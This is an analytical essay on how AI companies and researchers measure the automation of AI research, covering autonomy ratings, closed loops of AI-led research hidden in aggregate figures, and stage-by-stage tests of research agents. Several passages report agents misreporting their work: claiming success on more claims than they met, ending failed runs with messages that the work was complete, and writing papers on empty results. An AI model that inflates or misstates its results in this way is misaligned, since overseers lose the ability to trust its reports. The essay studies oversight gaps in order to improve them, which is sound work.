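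Design is harder to rate than monitoring, because ideas often come out of a conversation. OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae, those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the main ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas together with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

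That last case could be AL2 under Epoch AI's definitions, since a person drove the work and AI improved part of it. But AL2 seems too low if the idea was useless without the change. Like the Agents4Science grades, the rubric measures how much of the work AI did, not how much its contribution mattered.

### Two companies at 26%

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) object that when a company adds up its task ratings, the aggregate share can conceal closed loops. AI may already lead every task in one line of research while people are still involved in most of the company's work overall.

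Two hypothetical companies illustrate the difference. Each has 100 lines of research, such as improving training data or making models faster, and each line has 50 equally weighted tasks.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at AL4 | All 50 in 26 of the lines, none in the other 74 | 13 in each of the 100 lines |
| Total at AL4 | 1,300 of 5,000 | 1,300 of 5,000 |
| Share that AI leads | 26% | 26% |
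| Lines that AI leads throughout | 26 | 0 |

At Company B, people closely direct or carry out 37 tasks in every line of research, so they have many chances to notice when the work is going wrong. At Company A, AI can take 26 lines from the choice of experiment to the written result while people only supervise and approve. If those lines improve the models that do the research, later work in the same lines may go faster. The two companies report the same number even though Company A is much closer to automated self-improvement.

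If all research lines are the same size, a 26% share of AI-led tasks is compatible with any proportion of wholly AI-led lines from zero to 26%. A separate share for each of Epoch AI's six categories might not narrow this down. Company A would report 26% in all six, and so would Company B if its 13 AI-led tasks were spread evenly over the categories. An autonomy profile of a whole company can therefore hide the proportion of wholly AI-led lines, as a single level can, because it doesn't show which tasks belong to the same line.

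Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report automation levels for each category of task and also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Only the flag would distinguish the two companies. It would be harder to apply to real research than to the invented lines, because real projects share code, data and staff. A company could also avoid raising a flag by defining its lines so broadly that each one contained at least one task done by a person.

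A flagged line wouldn't necessarily be out of human control, because at AL4 people still correct the work and approve the results. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully they check. AL4 covers both a reviewer who repeats the main analysis before approving it and one who approves forty results in a morning, though only the first offers much protection.

The paper shows that the 26% could include closed loops, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has any. The rise in that figure also can't support the executive summary's conclusion that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, including safety assessments, because the tasks that Claude leads might be mostly coding and monitoring. The paper later says that people still set the higher-level directions and control the most consequential approvals.

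### Decisions that are missing from the list

A flag for AI-led research would still depend on which tasks the taxonomy includes. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next, whether to commit a large amount of computing to a project, and which changes to put into the main model. It omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could rate every listed task accurately without ever disclosing that an agent had made such a safety-critical decision.

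Adding these decisions to the list would help, but the aggregate share would barely reflect them. A company might launch thousands of experiments for every decision about monitoring, so if AI took over all such decisions, the share might move by a fraction of a percentage point. A report should list these decisions separately, with the name or role of whoever has the final say.

Epoch AI also recognises that AI may make some tasks on its list unnecessary. People write memos to tell their colleagues what they have learned, but AI systems might share results in other ways. Memo writing would then disappear without having been automated. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the output of thousands of agents. To compare one year with another, companies would have to publish every change to the list and ideally rate both the old and new versions.

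These details matter more if governments start relying on the ratings. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require reporting similar to Anthropic's. If a law required only the aggregate share, Company A and Company B would submit the same figure.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". AL3 and AL4 are especially hard to tell apart, because "close direction" at AL3 can look much like "course correction" at AL4. Suppose an agent works for five hours, and a researcher steps in once to tell it that it chose the wrong dataset. One rater might see a small correction to work that AI led, and another might think the researcher made the decision that mattered. Such cases seem to be common, since OpenAI found that people had intervened in over half of the successful longer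 tasks.

Anthropic's 26% figure depends on this boundary, and its own models decided which side each piece of work fell on. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model may share the blind spots of the agents it rates, so it could count a faulty analysis as a completed task. It also has access only to what people have written down. If a researcher rewrites half of an agent's code and doesn't mention it on Slack, the records will make the agent look more independent than it was.

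A lenient rater could change the result considerably. Suppose AI really led 10% of the work, and the rater recognised all of it but also mistakenly promoted 18% of the remaining work to AL4. The index would then be

10% + 0.18 × 90% = 26%

A rater as lenient in February as in August would have produced a figure of at least 18% for February, but Anthropic reported less than 1%, so constant leniency can't explain the rise. The rater's errors might have increased, since more of the work was probably close to the boundary by August. The increase is still better supported than the exact level.

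Asking people instead of models brings other problems. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

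From 12 August to 29 October, METR later studied Anthropic much more closely, examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

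Staff had a more dramatic impression. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, employees with access to the most capable internal model said that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because faster individuals don't make a company faster to the same extent. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

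1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

A 12-fold gain on half the work makes the whole only about 1.8 times faster. The employees could therefore be right about the tasks they had in mind and still give a poor idea of the company's progress.

METR's assessment fits the general pattern of Anthropic's ratings, which put most of the work at AL3 and none at AL5. Staff told METR's researchers that progress came mainly from people working with AI rather than from fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. But METR was measuring the speed of progress, so its assessment doesn't confirm that 26% was the right share for AL4.

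Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR said that most of the evidence it had found most useful had been removed. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. That may be a good reason to keep methods secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the ratings, since a company can say who led a task without explaining how to do it.

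Raj reports that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics. They could regrade a random sample of the rated work without seeing the original ratings, using people or another company's model. With 200 tasks and a true share of 26%, chance alone would usually put their result between about 20% and 32%, which is precise enough to distinguish 26% from 10%. If the evaluators sampled whole lines of research instead of scattered tasks, they could also find out whether AI was already leading any of them from start to finish.

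## Whether research can be divided into stages

Every autonomy profile, including the Agents4Science checklist and Epoch AI's task list, assumes that people can tell the parts of research apart and grade each part alone. Regrading a sample of tasks could show whether a company's ratings are accurate, but it couldn't test this assumption. If the assumption is true, a system should get about the same grade for a stage no matter who did the earlier work.

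### The same project run in two ways

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by turning a published neuroscience paper into a project for AI systems. The neuroscience paper describes a program that works out movements from electrodes in the brain, which is difficult because the electrodes pick up different neurons from one recording session to the next. A system receives the research problem, the core idea and the data, then goes through seven stages, from reviewing the literature to writing the paper. It must establish ten claims, each with a fixed criterion. One criterion is that the program must keep at least 60% of its accuracy when only 20% of the recorded neurons remain.

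In an end-to-end run, the system has 72 hours and builds each stage on its own earlier work. In a stagewise run, it starts each stage in a fresh workspace with documents that describe what the published paper did in the earlier stages. When it runs experiments, for instance, it follows the paper's method and plan instead of its own.

Nine systems attempted the project end to end. Five were general-purpose coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with three different models, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. The other four added research skills or a whole research workflow to GPT-5.5. Three of the general-purpose agents (Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code and Kimi Code) also did the stagewise version. Each system ran twice in each mode it attempted, and two AI judges scored every run from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the three agents that worked in both modes:

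| Stage | End to end | Stagewise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the literature | 73.3 | 77.4 | 4 |
| Stating the claims | 56.9 | 62.5 | 6 |
| Designing the method | 71.6 | 87.8 | 16 |
| Planning the experiments | 51.7 | 66.5 | 15 |
| Running the experiments | 50.3 | 73.6 | 23 |
| Analysing the results | 52.1 | 70.2 | 18 |
| Writing the paper | 47.1 | 49.2 | 2 |
| Overall (half of it from running) | 53.9 | 70.6 | 17 |

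Running the experiments is the second-weakest stage end to end but the third-strongest with the paper's inputs, so whether it would appear as a bottleneck or a relative strength in a profile depends on the mode used. In the first run, the original judge found that the three agents met seven, eight and seven of the ten claims when working stage by stage, but only one, one and three end to end.

Most of the gain in running experiments came from results that supported the claims, rather than from code that ran properly. In its end-to-end run, for example, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on eight claims but met three. For the claim about losing neurons, it tested only the condition in which 70% of them remained, so it had no evidence about what happens at 20%. Such a flaw may begin in the plan, but it also lowers the score for running the experiments.

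Across all nine systems, the end-to-end score was 42.2 for running experiments, compared with 60.9 for the four design and planning stages. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover known findings, traced each error to the stage where it first arose and found that most came from planning the research and drawing conclusions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and a language model did the tracing. But a low score for a stage doesn't show that the problem started there.

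### Inherited errors and divided attention

Better inputs probably don't explain the whole gain. The literature review comes first and has the same inputs in both modes, yet Codex scored 13 points higher on it in stagewise mode, while Kimi Code scored about 4 points lower. Some of the difference must therefore come from chance or from handling one stage at a time.

The scoring contributes too. The grading follows the published paper, so documents based on that paper also give the agents clues about the grading criteria. An analysis of a failed experiment can't earn full marks, however good it is, so the analysis grade partly repeats the experiment grade. The two judges also disagreed widely at times, giving one of Claude Code's stagewise analyses 77.5 and 7.5. All three agents still scored higher overall with the stagewise setup in every run under both judges, and also in the first run of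 a second project, on forecasting. There is good evidence for the direction of the effect in these two projects, but not for its size.

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the causes in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. Their agents analysed videos of flies in experiments that use light to switch on chosen neurons. The work had seven stages, from tracking the flies to testing whether the light changed how they walked. Claude Code passed the final statistical stage in all three trials when it did that stage alone, and in none when it did the whole project. When the researchers replaced all its earlier outputs with correct ones, it passed in two of three trials, so most of the loss in this small test came from errors carried over from earlier stages.

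Agents did worse on some stages in the full project even though those stages didn't depend on earlier outputs. One was training models to locate 21 points on each fly's body. In the full project, agents trained these models for less time or left out techniques they had used when they did the stage alone. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for this stage and for recognising walking broke the required format, although the instructions contained the same information in both settings. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of managing a long task, which correcting the inputs would not fix.

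A grade for a single stage therefore describes how well a system works for a team that supplies good inputs and gives it one job at a time. Many laboratories will use AI this way, and for them it's the right grade. It is much less informative about how well a system works when it carries out every stage itself. *YouRA* (2026) reports a related result for the research system it presents, also called YouRA. The system's ideas and proposals scored no better than those of a rival, MLR-Agent, and scored worse with one language model, but its finished research scored higher.

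### Seven stages at 90%

Accurate grades still wouldn't be enough to work out how often a whole project succeeds. Suppose each of seven stages succeeds 90% of the time, a project succeeds only if every stage does, and failures are independent. The probability that the project succeeds is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Other assumptions give very different answers with the same 90% for each stage:

| Assumption | Projects that succeed |
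|---|---|
| No two stages ever fail in the same project | 30% |
| Failures are independent | 48% |
| Half the projects are easy (98% per stage) and half are hard (82%) | 56% |
| All the stages fail in the same projects | 90% |
| Failures are independent, and a final check finds and repairs 25% of failed projects | 61% |
| Failures are independent, and a final check finds and repairs 80% of failed projects | 90% |

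When failures are correlated, they fall in fewer projects, so the overall success rate is higher. The profile is the same in the first four rows, but the success rate ranges from 30% to 90%.

One published result is close to what independent failures would produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, tested their own research system on 40 projects in AI and language processing, with an average of 12.7 requirements each. The system met 82.1% of the requirements but completed only four projects, or 10%. If failures were independent, the expected completion rate would be about 0.821^12.7, or 8%. Four successes are too few to show that failures were independent, and requirements aren't the same as stages. Still, a reader who saw only the 82% would badly overestimate how many projects the system completed.

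Multiplying the stages' accuracies can also underestimate overall accuracy. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system for reviewing medical studies, has ten stages, and its developers calculate that 95% accuracy in each would give 60% overall. They think the real figure would be higher because people correct some mistakes and others don't cause further errors. For example, a wrongly excluded study is missing from the review but doesn't necessarily corrupt the rest.

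A project can reach the right answer even if one of its stages fails. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests agents on simulated patient data, and some of them ran an analysis and then ignored it. The scoring covers only the final claims, so an agent could get full credit for a correct claim without an analysis to support it. Whether such a project succeeded depends on whether people want the answer or the evidence for it.

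### Can a late check rescue the project?

A final check helps only if it detects what went wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempted complete scientific workflows. In one of the programs used to run the agents, 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete. If agents recognised and repaired all of the other 24.5%, the seven-stage project would succeed about 61% of the time. This assumption is generous, because noticing a failure is easier than repairing it.

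An agent can easily miss a small mistake it made early on. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example in which an agent measured the errors of weather forecasts on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. It divided by 121 instead of 240, which made every error about 1.4 times too large (√(240/121)). The comparison between forecasting systems still looked right because the same factor applied to all of them. The agent reviewed its own work, found nothing suspicious, and reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9.

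A separate AI reviewer may do no better if it reads only the evidence that the writer selected. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) warns that such reviewers check whether a report is internally consistent and miss errors made earlier in the research. A late check would probably need its own access to the data to come near the 80% in the table.

A check can also come too late. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varied when people helped an automated research system on ten machine-learning topics. An AI judge accepted two papers when the system worked alone, three when people helped only before the experiments, three when they helped only afterwards, and seven when they helped at selected points throughout. People who arrived after the experiments could make the claims more honest but couldn't supply missing evidence. Ten topics are a small sample, but the result suggests that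 the value of human work at one stage depends on what people did at another, which a profile can't show because it lists the two contributions separately.

### How finely to cut

AutoResearchClaw first divided research into 12 stages. In one of them, a language model searched the literature, selected papers and extracted the useful knowledge all at once. The results were poor, and the damage grew in later stages. With more than 30 stages, the system spent too much effort reconstructing the context at each one. AutoResearchClaw settled on 23 stages by trial and error. Each stage has required inputs and outputs, and its work must pass a test before the next stage begins. For instance, at least two of the proposed hypotheses must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show them to be wrong.

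This rule is meant to produce a system that works well, so the best number of stages could change with a better language model. The rule also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. AutoResearchClaw came last of the nine systems in the brain-recording project, with an overall score of 21.4. It failed at the same stage in both runs, once because of missing software and once because it misidentified the dataset.

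Epoch AI splits a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. Its researchers divided work that requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will do it. They decided against dividing tasks by the usual phases of building a model, partly because writing code for experiments would appear in several phases. Their rule suits forecasting, since a task whose parts are automated at different times has no single date of automation. But applying the rule requires a forecast of when each part will be automated, and people who use the list of tasks may disagree with that forecast.

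A third rule is to divide the research where somebody can check the output. *Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, has to pass quality gates between stages so that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong form of a protein, doesn't waste hours of computing later. This rule is best for catching errors, but it would leave a long stretch of research as one stage if nothing in the middle could be checked.

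These rules produce different profiles for the same system. Eight of AutoResearchClaw's 23 stages come after the decision to write up the results, from outlining the paper to verifying its citations. A system that automated only those eight would cover 35% of the stages. On the list that Jiang and colleagues use, nearly all of that work belongs to paper writing, which is one of seven stages, or 14%.

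The number of stages also affects the compounding calculation. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, a 12-stage project has a 28% chance of success and a 23-stage project has a 9% chance. But splitting the same project into more stages doesn't make it fail more often. If a stage that succeeds 90% of the time is split into two independent stages, each must succeed about 95% of the time. A grade therefore means little without the list of stages it came from, and it doesn't apply to a longer or shorter list.

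### One decision in two stages

Results that send researchers back to the beginning are hard to place in any list of stages. In the battery project, the analyst saw that the additive worked too early to fit the group's explanation, so the group replaced its hypothesis. That decision belongs to both analysing, because it involved interpreting a measurement, and forming hypotheses, because it changed what the group believed.

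AutoResearchClaw makes this decision a separate stage. After analysing the results, the system can proceed to writing, refine the experiment, or "pivot", which takes it back to forming hypotheses. But this doesn't settle how to grade the other stages. Suppose a person approves the first hypotheses and the system later pivots without asking. The profile would show that a person had approved the hypotheses, even though nobody had approved the ones in the paper.

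One solution is to grade every pass through a stage. AutoResearchClaw allows two sets of hypotheses and ten rounds of experiments for each, so a full record could need 20 grades for analysis alone. Another solution is to grade only the last pass, but the record would then not show who recognised that the first idea was wrong.

The brain-recording project can't show how well systems make such decisions, because its ten claims and their criteria are fixed from the start. An agent with a good reason to replace one of the claims would lose points for doing so. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may undervalue valid alternatives to the published design.

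### Machines that skip the stages

Epoch AI acknowledges a more basic problem with its list, which is based on how people work. AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human AI research at all, and the list would then miss what mattered. For example, a machine might test thousands of variations without stating a hypothesis. Grading it 0 for forming hypotheses would suggest that people had to form them, even though nobody formed any.

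There is a little evidence that agents depart from human stages when they can. Horstmann and colleagues gave agents only the raw fly data and the scientific goal, and the agents always used fewer stages than the scientists. Only the first and last stages appeared in every trial, and the agents merged the others or replaced them with something simpler. None of these trials passed, and the one that merged the most stages scored worst, so the agents had taken shortcuts rather than found a better way to do the research. But agents that received all the stages did no better on the final result, so following the human division wasn't enough either.

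This objection is mostly about future systems. The systems tested so far usually follow human stages because people built the workflow or wrote the instructions. A profile could describe these systems reasonably well but fail to describe a machine that no longer needs those instructions.

### A profile of decisions

One reply to both objections is to grade decisions instead of stages. A decision to change the question would then be graded once, however many stages it involves, and a machine that merged the stages would still have to decide what to study and what counts as enough evidence.

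One of AutoResearchClaw's ten topics required the system to compare methods of cross-validation, which repeatedly hold back part of a dataset to estimate how well a model will do on new data. When the system worked alone, all eight methods produced identical results, with an estimated error of exactly zero. It wrote a complete paper anyway. Its safeguard against invented numbers did not flag the zeros, because they were real measurements. In another run, people intervened at selected points, and the system compared nine procedures that gave different results.

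| Decision | System alone | With human help | Stages involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the experiment reveal a difference between the methods? | The system continued despite identical results | People told it to check | Designing, running, analysing |
| Is there time for the slowest method, which holds back one example at a time? | Left to the system | People told it to check | Designing, running |
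| How much can the paper claim? | Left to the system | People told it to stay within the recorded results | Analysing, writing |

A stage profile would show the run without help as more autonomous at several stages and wouldn't show where the human help mattered. The decision profile identifies the question that rescued the experiment and who asked it, without assigning the question to one of three stages. The decision profile would work equally well if the system designed, ran and analysed the experiment in a single step.

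Deciding which decisions to list is much harder. The system that Li and colleagues tested called its language model about 505 times per project, and each call could contain several choices. Somebody has to pick out the important ones, which is easy in the cross-validation example only because the failure is already known. When the system worked alone, it may never have considered whether the methods differed, so a record of its decisions could leave out the most important one.

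A fixed list of questions, written before the project starts, would avoid some of this and make projects easier to compare. Whoever writes the list would have to anticipate what could go wrong, and the system would have to act on the answers. AutoResearchClaw's coding instructions already call for a short trial that warns if every method scores the same, but the system still wrote a paper about eight identical results.
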